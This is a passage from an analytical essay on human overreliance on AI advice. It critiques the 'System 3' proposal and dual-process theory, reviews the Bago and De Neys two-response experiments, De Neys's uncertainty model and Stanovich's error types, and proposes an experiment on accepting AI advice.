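In the closest follow-up, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following AI advice is usually rational, which makes it hard to tell surrender from sensible delegation. They therefore chose film questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. These questions also have no common wrong answer that most people would give anyway, so when access to AI lowered accuracy, it must have displaced correct answers. The effect persisted when the advice appeared automatically, so it doesn't depend on who chooses to ask.

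This improves on the puzzles, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about rationality, because the participants didn't know that the AI was bad at film details. It is reasonable to delegate to a source one has good reason to trust, even if a researcher has arranged for the source to be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues leave the cause open. People may trust the AI, may find it easier to commit themselves when they have a ready answer, or may take a fluent answer as a sign that they know enough.

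### What the name adds

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents System 3 as being as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. The experiments can't show that, since they covered seven puzzles and people left the chatbot closed for nearly half of them. It is also doubtful whether System 3 is the same kind of thing as the other two. Systems 1 and 2 are supposed to be different ways of thinking, whereas System 3 differs in that the answer comes from outside the head, as it also would from an encyclopedia or a friend. A person who reads a chatbot's reply still has to understand it and decide whether to use it, with whatever kinds of thinking they already have.

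A new system would be justified if it predicted something that the older ideas don't. Shaw and Nave predicted that people would consult the chatbot often, that their accuracy would rise and fall with the chatbot's, and that pay and feedback would make them more critical. Someone who believed only that people save effort and trust ChatGPT would have predicted the same. Shaw and Nave also predicted that time pressure would increase reliance, but that prediction mostly failed.

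The theory can also fit almost any behaviour. It allows System 3 to replace intuition or to suppress, support or provoke deliberation, and its hybrid routes cover cases such as checking an answer and then adopting it. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) discusses an earlier proposal by Chiriatti and colleagues that treats AI as "System 0". Two groups gave the same thing different numbers, which suggests that the numbering explains little.

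The distinction between offloading and surrender is more useful, although later writers have blurred it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which is about software teams, calls offloading a rational choice but says surrender can be intentional too. A programmer who knowingly accepts code without reading it, because reading it would take all day, would then be surrendering strategically. If so, the difference has to be whether the person still understands the problem, since both offloading and surrender can be strategic.

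Researchers can measure understanding. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes students who spent less time on maths problems and learned less when they used generative AI. The paper argues that calculators didn't harm learning in this way because they left the reasoning to the student. Effort saving also predicts the loss, since students who do less of the work usually learn less from it, but the evidence does at least concern what people understood. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants only had to type an answer. A second bat-and-ball puzzle with different numbers and no chatbot would have shown which of them had followed the reasoning and which had only copied the result.

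## Whether the System 1 and System 2 distinction holds up

Shaw and Nave add a System 3 to two systems that psychologists still argue about. Dual-process accounts of automation bias usually assume that fast thinking accepts the aid's wrong advice and that slow thinking would correct the mistake if the person made the effort. If people rarely think in that order, a lack of effort may not explain why some people follow bad advice and others resist it.

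For a long time there was little evidence that people think of the wrong, intuitive answer first and then correct it. Frederick saw people cross out "10 cents" and write 5, but didn't report how many did so. People also tend to take longer over right answers than wrong ones, but *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) points out that this doesn't show what they thought of first. Someone who spends 20 seconds on the bat-and-ball problem may have spent all 20 on the algebra and never considered 10 cents.

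### Answering the same problem twice

Bago and De Neys had 419 adults answer each problem twice. People first gave whatever answer came to mind, then saw the problem again and could think for as long as they liked.

In one type of problem, a person was chosen at random from a group of 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers, and described as strong. Was this person more likely to be an engineer or a boxer? The description fits the stereotype of a boxer, but there were 199 times as many engineers, so an engineer is the better answer unless boxers are more than 199 times as likely as engineers to fit the description. The other type was a syllogism, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. In control problems, the tempting answer was correct.

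The four experiments differed in how they kept slow thinking out of the first answer:

- *Instructions:* people were only asked to be quick.
- *Deadline:* they had three seconds, about as long as another group had needed just to read the question and click.
- *Memory load:* they had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving the first answer.
- *Both:* they had the deadline, and had to remember the dots until they had given both answers.

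These are the averages for the problems with a tempting wrong answer:

| First answer, then final answer | Engineers and boxers | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

If slow thinking corrects fast errors, most right final answers should follow wrong first ones. But the share of right final answers that were right from the start was

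engineers and boxers: 30.0 / (30.0 + 10.1) = 75%

syllogisms: 42.3 / (42.3 + 6.0) = 88%.

These immediate right answers were no rarer with the deadline and the dots. People were right both times on 33% of the engineer problems and 50% of the syllogisms, compared with 27% and 35% when they were only asked to be quick. The extra thinking time raised accuracy by about seven percentage points on the engineer problems and two on the syllogisms.

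Still, the most common result was that people gave a wrong answer and then repeated it, as the cognitive-miser view predicts. The experiments cast more doubt on the usual explanation of how people get these problems right than on the explanation of why they get them wrong. For automation bias, this suggests that people who resist bad advice may have had a better first reaction and may not have thought any harder than those who follow it.

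### How to be right in three seconds

Each problem offered only two answers, so some of the quick right answers must have been lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys reply that people did far better than chance on the control problems. That rules out everybody guessing, but not some people. Suppose that a share g of first answers are guesses and the rest follow the temptation. On the control syllogisms 77% of first answers were right, so

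(1 − g) + g/2 = 0.77, and g = 0.46.

Guessing would then produce right first answers to 23% of the tempting syllogisms, but the actual figure was 46%. For the engineer problems, guessing would produce 7%, but the actual figure was 33%. So guessing might explain only half of the quick right answers to the syllogisms and about a fifth of those to the engineer problems.

The three-second limit was also looser than it sounds, because it began when the last line appeared, after people had already seen the start of the problem for four seconds. Choosing the engineer requires no knowledge of probability. People only have to notice that 995 is bigger than 5, which is as much of a shortcut as relying on the stereotype. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, accepts that some quick logical answers may depend on surface features that usually accompany valid arguments.

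The bat-and-ball problem is a harder test because people aren't shown the right answer. In the seven studies of *The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019), people whose final answer was the correct 5 cents had often given it immediately, under time pressure and memory load. They often struggled to justify it until they had time to think, so people may use slow thinking more to explain a right answer than to find it.

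Slow thinking still helps somewhat. De Neys cites a large 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which limits on thinking lowered accuracy on various standard reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. The two-response experiments may also underestimate how much slow thinking helps, because people who have just committed to an answer may stick to it to be consistent. But if slow thinking were the main source of right answers, we would expect limiting it to lower accuracy by more than ten points.

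### Objections to having two systems at all

People usually describe System 1 as unconscious, effortless, unintentional and uncontrollable, and System 2 as conscious, effortful, intentional and controllable. Four features with two values each can combine in 16 ways, and this description allows for only two of them. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that nobody has shown that the features go together and that researchers should give up the distinction.

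Their own example is the answer "10 cents". The online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* summarises the answer as uncontrollable, because people can't make a different one come to mind first, but also intentional, because it comes only to somebody trying to solve the problem. The first claim is too strong, since some people in the two-response studies began with 5 cents. The second seems right, and it applies to AI advice too, since a recommendation on a screen has no effect on a decision the reader isn't trying to make.

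Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that researchers cannot isolate the two systems. If the systems are separate, it should be possible to observe one working without the other. De Neys concedes that no experiment can guarantee this, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how short a time limit or how heavy a memory load would stop slow thinking altogether. This weakens his own experiments, but it weakens the traditional view at least as much, because its defenders can attribute any quick correct answer to brief deliberation, and so no result could be evidence against it.

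Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, and can follow the same ones. A trainee pharmacist might work through the rule "question any dose above the daily maximum" step by step, and ten years later apply it at a glance. On this view, both kinds of judgment come from one process, which takes more or less effort depending on the problem and the person's practice.

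Dual-process theorists often claim both that the features of thinking form two clusters and that a separate system lies behind each cluster. Sorensen (2016), in *The Unity of Higher Cognition*, separates these claims. Even if the clusters existed, one process could produce them. Difficult problems take people longer, fill their working memory and hold their attention, so slowness, effort and awareness would tend to occur together even with a single process.

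Evans and Stanovich reply that these critics attack a generic theory that few specialists hold, though they agree that some of the criticisms work against some theories. Their own version defines Type 2 processing by its use of working memory and requires only that Type 1 processing be autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, without higher-level control. For example, a fluent reader who sees the word "stop" can't help reading it.

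Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a defining feature predicts nothing if it is unconnected to anything else. They also quote several of their opponents, who still describe Type 1 processing as fast, effortless and so on. The quotations are embarrassing for those opponents, but the first point goes a little too far. If some kinds of judgment need working memory, then having to remember dots at the same time should impair those judgments but not others, and an experiment can test which ones.

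The narrower definition also changes what "System 1" could mean in research on automation bias. Reading an AI's recommendation is autonomous for a fluent reader, and the feeling that it sounds right may be too. Clicking "accept" isn't autonomous, because the reader can choose not to click. On this definition, a Type 1 process might incline the reader to accept the advice, but it wouldn't be enough to explain the decision to accept it.

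### How people know when to think harder

De Neys keeps the distinction between intuition and deliberation but revises how they interact. In the traditional account, System 2 monitors System 1 and intervenes when their answers conflict. But the answers can't conflict until System 2 has produced one, and by then it is already running. AI users have the same difficulty, because they can't know that careful thought would contradict the advice until they have done the thinking.

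His solution is that intuition can supply both answers. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty depends on how close the strengths are:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|.

When U rises above some threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Deliberation changes the strengths, and the person stops when U falls below the threshold again.

Suppose a dermatologist looks at a mole, and "harmless" has a strength of 0.6 and "cancer" 0.5. Then U = 0.9. If the threshold is 0.7, the dermatologist thinks further. Now suppose that an AI's verdict of "harmless" raises the strength of that answer to 0.9. Uncertainty falls to

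1 − |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.6,

and the dermatologist stops. This looks like effort saving from the outside, but the dermatologist hasn't avoided any work that seemed necessary. They simply feel sure, much like the recruiter in Chaiken's model who is already confident enough. If the AI had instead raised "cancer" to 0.6, the two answers would have been equally strong and the dermatologist would have thought harder. Wrong advice should therefore do most damage when it agrees with what the person already suspects.

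Nobody can use the formula to forecast a particular decision without a way to measure the strengths and the threshold beforehand. The formula also assigns the greatest possible uncertainty to two very faint hunches of equal strength, which De Neys acknowledges is probably wrong.

In a commentary published with De Neys's article, Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi complain that the threshold is mysterious and that the model leaves out instructions, time pressure, ability and anxiety. They add that someone who remained unsure would have to think forever. That last objection is a bit unfair, because De Neys suggests that people might stop deliberating because of the downsides of continuing, though he leaves the details to later research.

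Ackerman and Morsanyi prefer a model in which people need less confidence to accept an answer the longer they think, and set a limit on how long they are willing to spend. When they reach the limit, they may say that they don't know or ask for outside help. On this model, some people open a chatbot after making an effort, because they have run out of ideas. Records of chatbot use wouldn't distinguish them from people who never tried, unless the researchers also recorded what people did beforehand.

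### Three ways to go wrong

In 2018, Keith Stanovich distinguished three reasons why people give a tempting wrong answer. They may lack the knowledge (which he calls "mindware") to do better. They may have the knowledge but fail to detect that it conflicts with their first answer. Or they may detect the conflict but fail to override that answer.

Suppose that a reviewer approves a wrong emissions figure from an AI:

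| Failure | What happened | Whether effort saving explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The reviewer never learned the reporting rule that the figure breaks | No, unless the rule was easy to look up |
| Undetected conflict | The reviewer knows the rule but doesn't notice that it applies | Perhaps, if they barely looked; not if they looked with ordinary care |
| Failed override | The reviewer suspects an error but approves the figure anyway | Yes, if they could have gone on checking but didn't want to; a full working memory would fit the limited-capacity version instead |

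An earlier chapter by Stanovich, *Overcoming Miserly Processing* (2016), likewise separates errors people make by saving mental effort from errors caused by missing or faulty knowledge. Studies of AI advice often don't make this distinction. Beck's participants missed far more of the errors that depended on the reporting rules than of the simpler ones, probably because they lacked the knowledge to spot them. Counting every missed error as overreliance makes people look lazier than they were.

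Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, tested another part of Stanovich's theory, in which practice gradually makes knowledge automatic. In this theory, someone who has barely learned a rule won't notice when a tempting answer breaks it. With more practice they notice and can override the answer, and eventually the right answer comes to mind by itself. Burič measured how automatic people's knowledge was by giving them problems with no tempting answer, under a deadline and a memory load.

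The 196 participants solved an average of 0.86 of four tempting syllogisms, compared with 3.54 of four control ones. Those whose knowledge was more automatic did slightly better on the tempting problems (correlations of .19 for syllogisms and .29 for base rates). But on all but one measure they were no better at detecting conflict, as judged by whether tempting problems slowed them down or made them less confident. Burič suggests that if the right answer comes to mind strongly enough, the wrong one may not compete with it, so there is no conflict to detect. The three failures can still be useful categories even if Stanovich is wrong about how practice connects them.

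Other researchers have examined how many errors come from cognitive miserliness. If capable people fail the Cognitive Reflection Test because they don't bother to use their ability, a warning about the trick should help those with a large working memory the most. Rachev, Peycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Does performance on the cognitive reflection test indicate cognitive miserliness?*, ran two studies and found in both that it did not. People with a larger working memory did better with or without the warning. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, analysed how long 391 people took over the same test and concluded that miserliness plays only a limited role.

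These results matter for automation bias because researchers often compare wrong AI advice to "10 cents". Failing one of these puzzles, or failing to notice a chatbot's wrong answer to one, is poor evidence that a person is unwilling to think. But the results don't show that people will check advice whenever they can, since solving a puzzle that someone has set you differs from checking an answer you already have.

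### Uncritical does not mean System 1

The claim that people accept AI advice uncritically because they are using System 1 is circular if their uncritical acceptance is the only evidence that they are using System 1. The same applies to the claim that a pause or a bonus "engaged System 2" when the only sign of this is that people made fewer mistakes. They might have made fewer mistakes because they saw the evidence before the advice, or because feedback taught them the trick.

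Response times don't remove the problem, because users can spend a long time on an answer and still accept it. De Neys notes that people often use deliberation to find reasons for an answer they already favour. An AI's explanation provides such reasons, so a user could study it for ten minutes and become more convinced of a wrong answer. Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that extra time can make people more likely to draw conclusions that fit their beliefs. Some users also accept an AI's answer because they have already thought carefully about the AI's record.

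A fast response also doesn't show that a separate system was at work. An experienced pharmacist may see at once that an AI has suggested ten times the usual dose. This takes little effort, yet it is the critical judgment that System 2 is supposed to provide. Dual-process theorists can explain the speed by saying that practice has made the knowledge automatic, while Kruglanski and Gigerenzer can explain it by saying that the pharmacist has become faster at applying a rule.

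### What the effort-saving explanation needs

Most claims about effort and automation bias don't depend on there being two systems. Kool's participants preferred the easier deck of cards, and that finding holds whether their thinking involves one system or two. The cost-benefit version works equally well if thinking is a single process that people can do more or less of. The limited-capacity version assumes that working memory has limits. As De Neys points out, single-process theories also allow that some answers take more time and mental resources than others.

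The low-motivation version still holds if it claims only that people dislike effort and will accept some mistakes to avoid it. It can no longer include the idea that effort reliably turns a wrong answer into a right one. In the two-response experiments, people who began with a wrong answer corrected it only 15% of the time on the engineer problems and 11% on the syllogisms, even with unlimited time. If checking AI advice works similarly, training that improves people's first reactions may help more than making them pause. De Neys mentions a few promising attempts to train intuition on reasoning problems.

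A two-response experiment with AI advice could test whether slow thinking corrects fast acceptance. Participants would see a case and the AI's answer, and accept or reject it within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots. They would then decide again without the time limit or the dots. Researchers would set the deadline in advance, based on how long another group took to read the material, so that they couldn't pick a convenient one afterwards. If slow thinking does correct fast acceptance, most people who finally reject wrong advice should have accepted it at first. If they mostly rejected it from the start, extra effort wouldn't explain their resistance.

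The AI would have to be right in some of the cases, because otherwise a person who quickly rejected everything would appear to have excellent intuition. Another group would answer without advice, to show how many people make the same mistake on their own.

Researchers could also use the experiment to sort the errors into Stanovich's three kinds. Participants who couldn't explain afterwards what was wrong with the advice they had accepted probably lacked the knowledge. If the rest were less confident in the wrong advice than in comparable correct advice, that would suggest they had detected a conflict and failed to act on it. This difference may be small, so the researchers would need many cases per person. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, people who gave the stereotyped answer both times were only about six points less confident in it, on a 100-point scale, than in their answers to the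 control problems.

Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether there are two systems. If remembering dots made people accept more wrong advice, this would show that rejecting that advice takes working memory, which a single process could also require. To support the claim that there are two distinct kinds of thinking, researchers would have to measure speed, awareness, control and sensitivity to memory load separately for the same decisions, and find that they vary together even among decisions of equal difficulty.
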